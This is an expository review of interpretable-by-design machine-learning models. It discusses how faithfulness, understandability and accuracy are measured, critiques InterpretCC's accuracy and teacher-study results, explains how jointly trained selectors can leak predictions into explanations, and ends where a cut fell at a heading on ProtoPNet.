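# Faithfulness, understandability and performance in interpretable-by-design models

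## Faithfulness, understandability and accuracy defined

An interpretable-by-design model is a machine-learning model whose explanation is part of the computation that produces its prediction. Most widely used models do not work this way. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of learned weights and returns an answer but nothing else that a person could read, so people call it opaque, or a black box. Anyone who wants a reason for the answer has to apply another method after training. That method produces a post-hoc explanation, which the model never uses.

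Interest in interpretable-by-design models comes mostly from fields where a prediction can change someone's life, such as medicine, criminal justice and credit. Users there want an explanation that is true of the model and that they can act on, without many more wrong predictions. *InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol et al., 2024) describes faithfulness, understandability and performance as a three-way trade-off in which most existing methods sacrifice at least one. Each property has its own tests, and a good result for one is weak evidence of a good result for the others.

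### Two ways to explain a refused loan

Suppose a bank rejects a loan application because its neural network, given two hundred facts about the applicant, predicted a 0.68 probability of default. To find a reason, the loan officer could use LIME, a popular post-hoc method. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs each through the network and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula may show that debt raised this applicant's predicted risk more than anything else. But the formula is a second, smaller model that approximates the network's behaviour for applications similar to this one, and the network did not use it to compute the 0.68.

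Now suppose the bank uses a scorecard. An applicant gets two points for debts above 40% of income, two points for a missed payment in the past year, and minus one for five years in the same job. The bank refuses anyone with three points or more. An applicant with high debts, a missed payment and a new job scores four points and is refused. The calculation is itself the reason for the refusal. The officer can redo the sum by hand and see that paying down the debts would lower the total to two, below the cutoff.

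Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no post-hoc explanation can match its model on every input, because one that did would make the original model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which cases those are. An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions but calculate them differently, so agreement alone does not make it faithful. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the linear model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a linear model that uses race can approximate a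 score that does not. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race.

Post-hoc methods also contradict each other. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, applied five of them to the same models of student success and the same students, and found systematic disagreement. Some of this may arise because the methods measure slightly different things, but a teacher who sees only one method's explanation can't tell whether the others disagree with it.

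### Faithfulness and how researchers test it

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did to reach its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce sentences that sound like good reasons, but nothing in its training makes them match the classifier's computation. Plausibility makes an unfaithful explanation harder to spot, because readers have less reason to doubt it. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a plausible but unfaithful explanation beside a prediction of reoffending could mistake it for the model's reasoning.

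Because of this distinction, faithfulness cannot be checked by asking people. Anyone who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to improve users' performance. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the highlighted words more than the highlighted punctuation, so their results improve, even though none of the highlights shows how the classifier reached its decision.

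Researchers therefore change the model's input and watch the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer, proposed two measures that later work took over. Write m(x)_j for the probability that model m gives to its predicted class j on input x, and r for the part of the input that the explanation picks out. Then:

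comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x without r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r alone)_j

In the loan example, suppose the explanation picks out debt and the missed payment. If the probability of default falls from 0.68 to 0.30 without these two facts, comprehensiveness is 0.38. If the probability is 0.60 with only these two facts, sufficiency is 0.08. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score. Removing facts requires a convention for filling the gaps, because a network with two hundred inputs still needs two hundred numbers. A common convention is to replace each removed value with that input's average.

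DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of scoring how important each word in a film review was to the same classifier. Attention weights, which set how much each position in a text counts when the network combines them, agreed better than LIME's scores with the words that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of ranking quality). But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.187 on average, against 0.129 for attention weights. By this test, then, the more plausible explanation was less faithful. Deleting words ranked highest by random scores lowered confidence by 0.058. Any such figure should come with a random baseline, because the size of the drop depends on the model as well as on the explanation.

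Erasure tests can misjudge an explanation, as the loan example shows. Suppose the network gives a high risk to anyone who has either high debts or a missed payment, and the applicant has both. Deleting the debts then changes almost nothing, so an explanation that lists only debt gets a comprehensiveness near zero even though the network used debt. The test assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify in the literature but do not endorse. An application with most of its facts blanked out is also unlike any the network has processed, so the network's output on it may be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour.

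A known ground truth avoids some of this. Swamy and colleagues use an artificial dataset of 5,000 cases in five clusters, each case with 20 inputs. The inputs that determine the label in each cluster are known, so a researcher can check whether the explanation lists the right ones. The researcher knows how the labels arose, but must still infer whether the trained model reaches them the same way. That inference is safer when the inputs are independent, as they are in this dataset, because one input cannot then stand in for another.

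The metrics themselves need testing. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) damaged explanations by known amounts and recorded which metrics detected the damage. One established metric, infidelity, failed to detect that an explanation had been shuffled. Metrics that favor explanations concentrated on few inputs scored the damaged version above the intact one. Selbæk and Hammer propose rebuilding the model's predictions from the explanation alone, by adding up the effect it assigns to each input, and measuring how well the result matches the model on new cases.

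Jacovi and Goldberg think the search for strict faithfulness is hopeless, because an explanation simpler than the model loses information and so will always misrepresent the model on some input. They conclude that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness, for a given model and task or even for a given region of inputs, and decide what degree is enough. Rudin starts from much the same observation but concludes that high-stakes decisions should not rely on post-hoc explanations.

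### Faithful by construction

Designers of interpretable models often skip the tests above because they consider their explanations faithful by construction. DeYoung and colleagues do so for text classifiers in which one network selects a few snippets of the text and another predicts the label from those snippets. Because the second network has no other input, they call the models inherently faithful and report only how well the snippets match the passages people marked.

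The guarantee is only that words outside the snippets did not reach the predictor. We still don't know how the predictor used the words it received, or why those words were selected. DeYoung and colleagues also note that the guarantee assumes two independent networks. If the two train together, the selecting network could in principle work out the answer itself and pass it on in code, for example by selecting a comma for every bad review.

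Attention is the standard cautionary example. Its weights are part of the model's computation, and researchers treated them as a built-in explanation until several papers questioned their faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that the weights may be unfaithful because earlier layers have already mixed information from the whole text into every position, so a large weight on the position of "dreadful" is not the same as a large weight on the word itself. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that inherent interpretability is a claim that should be tested in the same way as any post-hoc method.

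Two designs come up again and again in this field. A mixture of experts is a model made of several sub-networks, the experts, with a gate that decides which of them handle an input and with what weight. Its output is

output = sum over i of G(x)_i · f_i(x)

where x is the input, f_i(x) is the answer of expert i, and G(x)_i is the weight that the gate gives to that expert. Say a bank has one expert for income, one for debts and one for payment history. The gate gives them weights of 0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the last two return risks of 0.8 and 0.4. The output is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. The income expert has a weight of zero, so the model need not run it at all.

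Engineers adopted the design because of that saving. Mixtral, a language model that Swamy and colleagues cite, runs two of eight experts at each layer, so it uses about a quarter of the parameters it would otherwise need for each piece of text. An expert can serve this purpose without having a subject that a person could name. The formula shows exactly which experts contributed and how much. An interpretable design is meant to add meaning to it, for instance by restricting the input each expert receives, though the gate's choice of experts can still be opaque.

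Giving each expert a named role may not be enough to make it specialize. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, studied models that combine several kinds of data, such as a film's poster and its plot summary. Each expert is assigned to capture information that only one kind of data contains, that the different kinds share, or that emerges from combining them. The experts nonetheless tend to learn overlapping internal representations. Adding a training penalty on this overlap improved comprehensiveness and sufficiency on three benchmarks. The study considered only settings that lowered performance on validation data by at most two percentage points. The explanations were importance scores for inputs, computed from the trained model, so the result does not apply to the sum itself.

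A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts, which are properties that people have names for, such as "striped chest", and then predicts the label from those concepts. Designers can train the two stages one after the other or together. In an intervention, a user replaces a concept value that looks wrong, and the model recomputes the label.

### Understandability and how researchers test it

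Understandability is how well the intended users can grasp and use an explanation. It depends on who the users are and what task they have. Someone trying to prevent a medical error at a bedside has little time to read an explanation, while a scientist searching a large dataset for patterns may have days. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, draw this contrast and sort the ways of testing interpretability by how close they come to actual use.

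Application-grounded evaluation tests a system with real users doing their real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with its help. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such experiments to include human-written explanations as a baseline. The experiments are slow and expensive, and specialists have little time for them. Human-grounded evaluation keeps the essence of the task but simplifies it so that lay people can take part, which lets researchers recruit more participants for less money. In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher chooses a formal proxy for understandability and computes it without human participants.

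The usual stand-in for understandability is sparsity, which can mean few inputs, few active neurons, few experts or few non-zero weights, depending on the paper. Rudin justifies it for tabular data with the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once. That is a reason to prefer a scorecard with five lines to one with fifty, but it doesn't show that loan officers understand the five lines. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard stand-ins as most appropriate where experiments with people have already validated them. They also ask how to compare a model that uses few inputs with one that uses few prototypes, which are stored examples that the model compares with a new case.

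Studies with people also differ in what they count as success. Ratings are the easiest result to collect. Participants score an explanation for clarity or usefulness, or pick the better of two. These ratings measure plausibility, or how an explanation strikes people, and a participant can rate an explanation highly after misreading it.

In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A loan officer who can do this for the scorecard understands something about how it works. The experiment needs a control group without explanations, because people who simply solve the task themselves will match an accurate model most of the time. Poor predictions are hard to interpret, since the explanation may have been unreadable or false. Jacovi and Goldberg accordingly discuss forward simulation among the tests of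 faithfulness, and Doshi-Velez and Kim list it among the tests with lay people. Selbæk and Hammer's reconstruction test is an automated version that replaces the participants with a fixed formula, so it measures what the formula can extract from an explanation and not what a person can understand.

Human-AI team accuracy is the accuracy of people's final decisions when they have the model's help. Of these measures, it is the closest to what a bank or hospital cares about, and success at forward simulation does not guarantee it. A loan officer may correctly predict every scorecard result and still lend to someone who lost a job last week, a fact the scorecard omits. To raise team accuracy, people have to follow the model where it is right and overrule it where it is wrong. Whether the team's accuracy counts as an improvement also depends on the comparison. If the officer alone is right in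 75 cases out of 100, the model alone in 85 and the two together in 80, the model has helped the officer, but the bank would have made more correct decisions by using the model alone.

### Accuracy and the dispute over its price

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, or a related score, on cases not used in training. It is compared with the accuracy of an opaque model on the same data, and the result depends heavily on which opaque model is chosen. Rudin objects to comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. A comparison can also be unfair to the opaque model, since bad tuning makes any interpretable rival look better.

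Many researchers expect interpretable models to be less accurate. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes accuracy as generally falling as interpretability rises, with rule sets, decision trees and linear models among the most interpretable. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is *necessary*. Rudin allows that some application may need a black box, but had not found one in years of work in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. Simple and complex methods tend to perform similarly when the data come in columns with a clear meaning. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked for black boxes with explanations, but interpretable models did just as well. In a project on failures of New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains when it could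 understand its models well enough to find and correct faults in the data.

In another of Rudin's examples, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. This is weaker evidence because, by Rudin's own account, experts designed COMPAS by hand, which makes it easier to match. Rudin does cite other studies in which standard machine-learning tools also did no better on this task.

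Rudin explains the examples with a general argument about what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. Many different models often fit a finite dataset about equally well, which is why quite different algorithms so often get similar scores. The Rashomon set is then large and varied, so it probably contains at least one model that people can understand. Rudin offers this as a conjecture and warns that such a model may be hard to find.

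*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) treats interpretability as a restriction on the models that a learning algorithm may choose from. Accuracy falls if the restriction excludes the most accurate model. For example, an additive model, which sums a separate effect for each input, cannot express a rule that debt is dangerous only for applicants with a new job. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy where interactions among many inputs dominate, but remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), an earlier survey, predicts that flexible models will be more accurate when the function to be learned is complex and the data are plentiful and varied. When data are scarce, a restriction can improve accuracy, because an algorithm with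 fewer models to choose from has less room to fit noise. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* therefore concludes that any relationship between accuracy and interpretability can arise, and that the losses reported in some papers are compatible with the gains reported in others.

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) defines a trade-off as a case where none of the accurate models is interpretable, and measures it by the accuracy given up. Rudin could accept this definition, but the disagreement is over how often such cases occur. The answer for tabular data may not hold for images or text, where a single pixel or word has little meaning by itself. Rudin believes that designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but this requires new architectures, and the evidence has to come from those architectures.

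Results so far are mixed on whether interpretable models are less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque ensembles were more accurate than interpretable models, but only by a limited margin. It also cites a study of public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Interpretable models can also require more computation and labour. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), an algorithm that finds decision trees with far fewer branches needed up to a hundred times the computing time of the ordinary one. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that an accurate interpretable model requires specialist labour. Rudin acknowledges both demands and considers them justified when the stakes are high. Rudin also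 proposes requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem, which would at least provide figures for each case.

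## InterpretCC, a mixture of experts over groups of inputs

InterpretCC is an attempt to combine faithfulness, understandability and performance in one design. The name is short for interpretable conditional computation, meaning that the network uses only some of its inputs, or runs only some of its parts, for each case. *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, feature gating and group routing, and applies them mainly to predicting which students will pass an online course.

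For each student, the network receives 45 weekly measures of activity, such as video clicks and forum visits, from the first 40% of the course. A teacher might read that the model selected only two aspects, regularity and video watching, and that "the model did not use any other aspects to make this prediction". In their conference slides, Swamy and colleagues conclude that guaranteed interpretability need not reduce performance or understandability.

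### Feature gating

Feature gating uses two neural networks that train together. The first, the discriminator, receives all 45 inputs and gives each one a score. InterpretCC removes the inputs with low scores, and the second network makes the prediction from the rest. InterpretCC can keep a different number of inputs for each student, with fewer for simple cases and more for complex ones.

Removing an input is a yes-or-no choice, which is a problem for training. A network learns by working out how a tiny change in each of its weights would change its error, but a tiny change in a score usually leaves a yes-or-no choice as it was. InterpretCC gets round this with a technique called Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the choice with a number m between 0 and 1. The usual form for a yes-or-no choice is

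m = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + g) / T))

where s is the discriminator's score, g is random noise, and T, the temperature, controls how close m tends to be to 0 or 1. Suppose the score for forum visits is 2 and T is 1. With noise of −0.5, m is 0.82, and with noise of −1.5 it is 0.62. If the threshold is 0.75, the second network receives the forum visits in the first case but not in the second. The noise makes the networks try different selections during training, and the discriminator can learn from the results because m changes smoothly with the score. Swamy and colleagues report good results with thresholds of about 0.7 to 0.8.

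The explanation is the list of inputs that passed the threshold. The second network can be as opaque as any other, so a teacher learns which measures it received but not how it combined them. On the course data, the list contains about 10% of the 45 measures, or four or five. The model kept about 40% of the 30 measurements in a breast-cancer dataset and about 60% of the words in short sentences from film reviews.

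### Group routing

Even four or five raw measures may mean little to a teacher, so group routing uses named groups of inputs. The designer assigns each input to exactly one group before training, and each expert in the mixture of experts receives only one group's inputs. The discriminator acts as the gate. It still receives all the inputs, but it returns one weight per group, and weights below the threshold become zero. The prediction is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs.

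For example, suppose the groups are regularity, quiz results and video watching. For one student, the gate's weights are 0.6, 0 and 0.4, and the three experts would predict chances of passing of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3. The output is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, so the model predicts a pass. The teacher can see the weights for regularity and video watching, but not that the quiz expert would have predicted a fail.

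During training, the mask is soft. No weight is exactly zero, so every expert contributes at least a little to each prediction and can improve. With a soft weight of 0.05, for instance, the quiz expert would add 0.01 to this student's output. After training, InterpretCC switches to a hard mask that sets the small weights to zero, so the closed groups no longer contribute anything.

InterpretCC chooses its experts once per prediction, rather than at every layer as Mixtral does, so one short list of groups shows which experts it used. The experts themselves are still opaque neural networks, although some other mixtures use simple experts.

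Swamy and colleagues tried three ways of grouping the course measures. First, they made one group from the measures used in each of ten papers on student behaviour. Second, they grouped the measures by learning patterns, such as effort, regularity and proactivity. Third, they prompted GPT-4 as an "expert learning scientist" to sort the measures into categories that are easy to understand. For news articles and film reviews, they used the ten main classes of the Dewey Decimal system, which libraries use to shelve books. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, which InterpretCC uses to assign the word to a Dewey subcategory. For example, it assigns "school" to education, and so sends the word to the expert for class 300, social sciences. Swamy and colleagues split the 30 breast-cancer measurements into three groups of ten, which they describe as one group for each cell nucleus.

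A group's name can still mislead users. On the news data, the expert for class 400, language, was among those activated most often, with 18,335 activations, although the articles are about world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology. Swamy and colleagues suspect that high weights for this class reflect words with little relation to the Dewey system, so a user who reads that "language" mattered may learn only that some words didn't fit any other class.

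### Accuracy on eight datasets

Swamy and colleagues compared InterpretCC with an opaque network, using a kind that had already worked well on each type of data. They also compared it with other interpretable models, including the neural additive model (NAM), which trains a separate small network for each input and adds up the outputs. A NAM's explanation lists each input's contribution, and the list is complete because the prediction is the sum of the contributions. But because every input contributes, the teacher gets a list of 45 numbers.

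A self-explaining neural network (SENN) learns its own concepts during training, along with a relevance for each concept that varies from case to case. In simplified form,

output = sum over i of relevance_i(x) · concept_i(x)

Nobody names these concepts in advance, so the user has to work out what typical examples of each concept have in common. The comparison also includes a version of SENN that scores the raw inputs instead of concepts. NAM and SENN would need major changes to handle text, so the text comparison uses FRESH, which selects one continuous passage and predicts from it alone.

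The table gives average accuracy in per cent. DSP, Geo, HWTS and VA are online courses that fewer than 30% of students pass, so a model that predicted failure for everyone would be right more than 70% of the time. The course figures are therefore balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on passing and failing students, on which such a model would score 50%.

| Dataset | Opaque network | NAM | SENN (inputs) | SENN (concepts) | Feature gating | Group routing |
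|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSP | 82.8 | 85.2 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 90.8 | 84.9 |
| Geo | 73.0 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 70.9 | 71.9 | 81.6 |
| HWTS | 73.9 | 73.1 | 68.6 | 75.1 | 82.9 | 78.3 |
| VA | 74.9 | 71.4 | 74.4 | 70.0 | 77.8 | 72.1 |
| Breast cancer | 89.7 | 88.8 | 80.5 | 85.3 | 78.2 | 94.9 |
| AG News | 89.9 | – | – | – | 85.7 | 90.4 |
| SST film reviews | 91.1 | – | – | – | 88.2 | 91.8 |
| Synthetic data | 86.7 | 87.9 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 89.5 | 89.5 |

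FRESH scored 88.7 on AG News, above feature gating, and 82.1 on the film reviews, well below it.

The choice of version matters on the breast-cancer data. Feature gating scored 78.2, against 89.7 for the opaque network, even though it kept about twelve measurements per patient. Swamy and colleagues suggest that this task needs more inputs. Group routing, which keeps or drops ten measurements at a time, scored 94.9. The test set was small, at about 57 patients (10% of 569), so group routing's gain over the opaque network amounts to about three patients, and feature gating's loss to six or seven.

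Swamy and colleagues report that InterpretCC matched or beat the opaque network in 15 of 16 comparisons. They count a result as a match if the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Each interval comes from only three training runs with different random seeds, so the intervals may overlap even when there is a real difference. For example, feature gating counts as a match on AG News although it scored 4.2 points lower. Some of the reported gains are also less certain than they look. The listed standard deviations for feature gating on the four courses are only 0.01 to 0.04, compared with 1.6 to 5.3 for the opaque network. If the smaller numbers are fractions rather than percentage points, the true spread is a hundred times larger.

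The results also favour group routing because the table reports the best grouping for each course, which was GPT-4's on DSP, the learning patterns on Geo and VA, and the ten papers on HWTS. These results average 79.2 over the four courses. Using one grouping for all four would have averaged 78.0 with GPT-4's, 77.1 with the patterns or 75.1 with the papers, against 76.2 for the opaque network (all calculated from the results for each course). The choice made a large difference on Geo, where the papers gave 69.6 and the patterns 81.6. Swamy and colleagues accept that a poor grouping can reduce accuracy, and argue that in practice an accurate prediction is not worth having if it makes the explanation less useful.

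So InterpretCC is competitive with these opaque networks on fairly small tasks, provided the designer can find out which version and grouping suit the data. The results don't show that it gains interpretability without losing performance.

### A faithfulness score that nobody measured

Swamy and colleagues give InterpretCC a faithfulness score of "always 100", which they deduce from its design. The predicting network or the experts receive only the selected inputs, so a list of those inputs must be correct. They also give "always 100" to NAM and both versions of SENN, although they criticise SENN in the same paper for lacking faithfulness. Post-hoc methods get "≤ 100", which is true of any score out of 100.

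The measured scores come from the synthetic dataset described earlier, which tests whether an explanation lists the inputs that produced the labels, not whether the model used those inputs. Feature gating scored 94.8 for overall agreement with the inputs that produced the labels, group routing 89.5, NAM 87.4 and LIME 84.8. Only the concept version of SENN, at 65.2, was significantly worse than feature gating. Integrated gradients, a post-hoc method, had the highest average agreement on the five most important inputs, with 92.0 against 88.0 for feature gating.

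The deduction also leaves out the discriminator, which receives every input and can therefore encode the prediction in its choice of groups. Suppose the discriminator predicts from quiz results that Ana will pass and Ben will fail. It activates only the video group for Ana and only the forum group for Ben. The video expert has learned to return 0.95 whatever it receives, and the forum expert to return 0.05. Both predictions may be right, but Ben's teacher reads that forum activity was the only aspect used and encourages him to post more. Ben's forum record had no effect on the expert's output, and the explanation omits the quiz results that determined the prediction.

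The gate's weights can encode the prediction itself as well as which groups to use. If one expert always returns 1 and another always returns 0, weights of 0.66 and 0.34 produce an output of 0.66. The discriminator then determines the entire prediction, since the experts' outputs don't depend on the input. Training for accurate predictions from few groups does not discourage this solution, because opening one group for each student already uses as few groups as possible.

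Swamy and colleagues made the discriminator opaque on purpose. They argue that users want to know which inputs the model used, because users can act on that but not on the reason for the selection. They add that an interpretable discriminator would be possible. But in Ben's case the list of inputs is misleading because it omits the reason for the selection. They acknowledge that explanations could mislead through unintended correlations, and encourage people to intervene when this happens. In their 2024 preprint, they claimed that a prediction was made "because and only because" of the listed categories. They dropped that phrase from the published version but still claim there that the model used no other aspects, which is true of the experts but not of the discriminator.

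### Selectors that encode predictions

This has happened in similar models. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train a selector together with a predictor, including L2X, which also uses Gumbel-Softmax. When L2X could select only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, it still identified 96.0% of the digits. The value of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits, so the selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer for the predictor in the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues also proved that the training objective favours this. If the inputs fully determine the label and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution selects at most one input.

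To detect the problem, they proposed EVAL-X, a separate model trained on randomly chosen inputs so that it cannot learn the selector's code. When they gave EVAL-X the pixels that L2X had selected, it identified 11.4% of the digits, about as many as guessing would. For INVASE, another method of this kind, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections, and its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. Two radiologists then ranked the explanations that four methods gave for 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X 3.57. Applying this remedy to InterpretCC would mean training the experts with randomly opened groups, so that each had to predict from its own inputs.

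A less extreme form of the problem seems especially likely in a mixture of experts, because the gate sends different kinds of cases to different experts. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain who have a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, images of the heart help to predict whether the patient will die. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can read the troponin value and pass on only the relevant image. The image does affect the prediction, but the explanation leaves out troponin. In artificial datasets with one such switching input, which mattered in every case, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, INVASE in 38% to 47%, and REAL-X in all of them.

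Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned the problem into a definition. An explanation encodes the label if the fact that the selector chose certain inputs is informative about the label even to someone who already knows the values of those inputs. For Ben, the figures might be

P(pass | three forum posts) = 0.40

P(pass | three forum posts, forum group open) = 0.05

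Based on the posts alone, he has a fair chance of passing, and the rest of the prediction comes from the fact that the group was opened. If an explanation does not encode, the two probabilities are equal.

By this definition EVAL-X is an imperfect detector. Puli and colleagues proved that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but short explanations often cannot reach that score. In their example, the label depends on three coin flips, a, b and c. It copies a when c is heads and b when c is tails, with a 10% chance of error. If an explanation may show only one coin, a selector that shows a or b, depending on c, gets a higher EVAL-X score than one that always shows c, even though it leaves out the coin that determines its choice. Someone who knew only the value of a would predict the label correctly 70% of the time, but a predictor that had learned that a appears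 only when c is heads would be right 90% of the time.

EVAL-X can also fail to detect encoding in explanations of real text. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), ten-word explanations of film reviews, built to encode the predicted label, reached an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%, high enough to escape detection. Puli and colleagues therefore developed another test, STRIPE-X, which accounts for the dependence in their definition. They used it to find encoding in explanations that a large language model had generated for film reviews.

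In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) showed that a selection method avoids this problem, which they call leakage, exactly when the probability of a selection depends only on the values of the selected inputs. To check InterpretCC for leakage, one can hold the values in a student's open groups fixed, change a value in a closed group, and see whether the gate opens different groups. If it does, the selection contains information that the explanation omits. A discriminator that takes every input will usually fail this check.

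REAL-X doesn't fully prevent leakage either. Oosterhuis and colleagues built a small problem with ten yes-or-no inputs, for which they could closely approximate the best accuracy possible without leakage for each number of selected inputs. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all exceeded that limit, so training on random selections reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

Their own method, SUWR, selects inputs in steps. Each step can use only the values already selected, and no step can be undone. No values are available at the first step, so the method must make that selection in the same way for every case. A course model using SUWR might always select the quiz results first and then use them to choose between regularity and video watching. The quiz results would then appear in every explanation, as they should, because they influence the next selection. SUWR needs more computation because the selector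 runs again at each step. On small images of digits and clothing, it was more accurate than REAL-X for the same number of selected inputs.

A newer method, *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026), still trains the selector and predictor together, but replaces the removed inputs with random values drawn from the data. Many earlier methods put in zeros, which show the predictor exactly what the selector removed. To fully guarantee against leakage, the random values would have to be consistent with the inputs that remain. Hide&Seek draws each value independently, which is easier but leaves leakage possible in theory, although Ellinson and colleagues found none in their experiments. The method could suit feature gating, where a single network receives the masked inputs. It would not be enough for group routing, because the output depends on which experts run and with what weights, whatever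 values fill the closed groups.

### What 56 teachers preferred

Swamy and colleagues tested understandability by asking 56 teachers to compare explanations. They recruited the teachers through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants, and picked four students at random from the DSP test data. For each student, the teachers saw the predictions of four models, each explained with a short text and a graph. The group-routing model used the learning patterns as its groups.

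The teachers rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on five criteria. An explanation was useful if it helped them understand the prediction, trustworthy if it let them judge whether to trust the model, and actionable if it helped them give the student feedback. It was complete if it had enough detail and concise if it had no unnecessary detail. The teachers also ranked the criteria by importance, and these rankings set the weights for the overall score.

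| Criterion | Weight | NAM | SENN | Group routing | Feature gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 3.25 | 3.30 | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.23 | 3.28 | 3.64 | 3.36 | 3.78 |
| Actionability | 0.21 | 3.08 | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.77 |
| Completeness | 0.16 | 3.18 | 3.76 | 3.10 | 3.67 |
| Conciseness | 0.12 | 3.13 | 2.82 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
| Overall | | 3.20 | 3.38 | 3.41 | 3.78 |

Teachers clearly preferred feature gating. Group routing, the version with named groups and experts, scored only 0.03 points more than SENN overall. Teachers found it the least complete of the four and less trustworthy than SENN. Its largest advantage was in conciseness, the criterion they considered least important. The study therefore gives little evidence that teachers find named groups easier to use than a short list of individual measures.

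Using an analysis of variance, Swamy and colleagues found significant differences between the models on every criterion. They then compared the models in pairs with Tukey's test, which corrects for the number of comparisons. They report that feature gating was significantly better than both NAM and SENN on everything except completeness. The trustworthiness result is surprising because feature gating led SENN by only 0.14 points, and the standard deviations were about 0.9. Even if every teacher rated all four students, giving 224 ratings per model, the standard form of Tukey's test would require a gap of about 0.23 for significance.

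The teachers also did not see the raw output of the rival models, NAM and SENN, which Swamy and colleagues had heavily reworked for people without technical training. For NAM, they highlighted the top five measures that raised the prediction, the top five that lowered it and five that had no effect, because they thought it would be unfair to show only five in total when the others also count. Eight learning scientists, who did not know which method was the new one, helped refine the materials in pilot studies. This work improved the comparison, but it means that the ratings apply to particular texts and graphs as well as to the models behind them. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this and say that general conclusions would need a larger study with other tasks and other kinds of expertise.

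*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* calls the experiment the first known perception study of intrinsically interpretable models. It measured only teachers' perceptions. The teachers did not have to predict a model's output from its explanation, so it is unknown whether they understood what they rated. The study also did not measure whether the model helped them identify struggling students more accurately, or whether their feedback would have improved anyone's results. A high actionability score means that teachers felt they knew what to tell the student. The model has only learned which habits correlate with passing, so a student who adopts them may still fail.

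Ratings cannot reveal an encoded prediction either. Ben's explanation names a single aspect of his behaviour that a teacher can easily discuss with him, so it might well score highly for conciseness and actionability. To find the fault, a researcher would have to keep the forum group open, replace Ben's forum record with another student's, and check whether the prediction changes.

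## Prototype networks for images and what people made of them

InterpretCC can explain a prediction by listing its inputs because teachers already understand measures such as forum visits. Individual pixels don't have that kind of meaning, so prototype networks explain an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images, as a birdwatcher might point out that a bird's head looks like a woodpecker's. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, on which many later prototype networks build. Rudin helped design ProtoPNet, which tests her belief that image models can be interpretable without losing accuracy.

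### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

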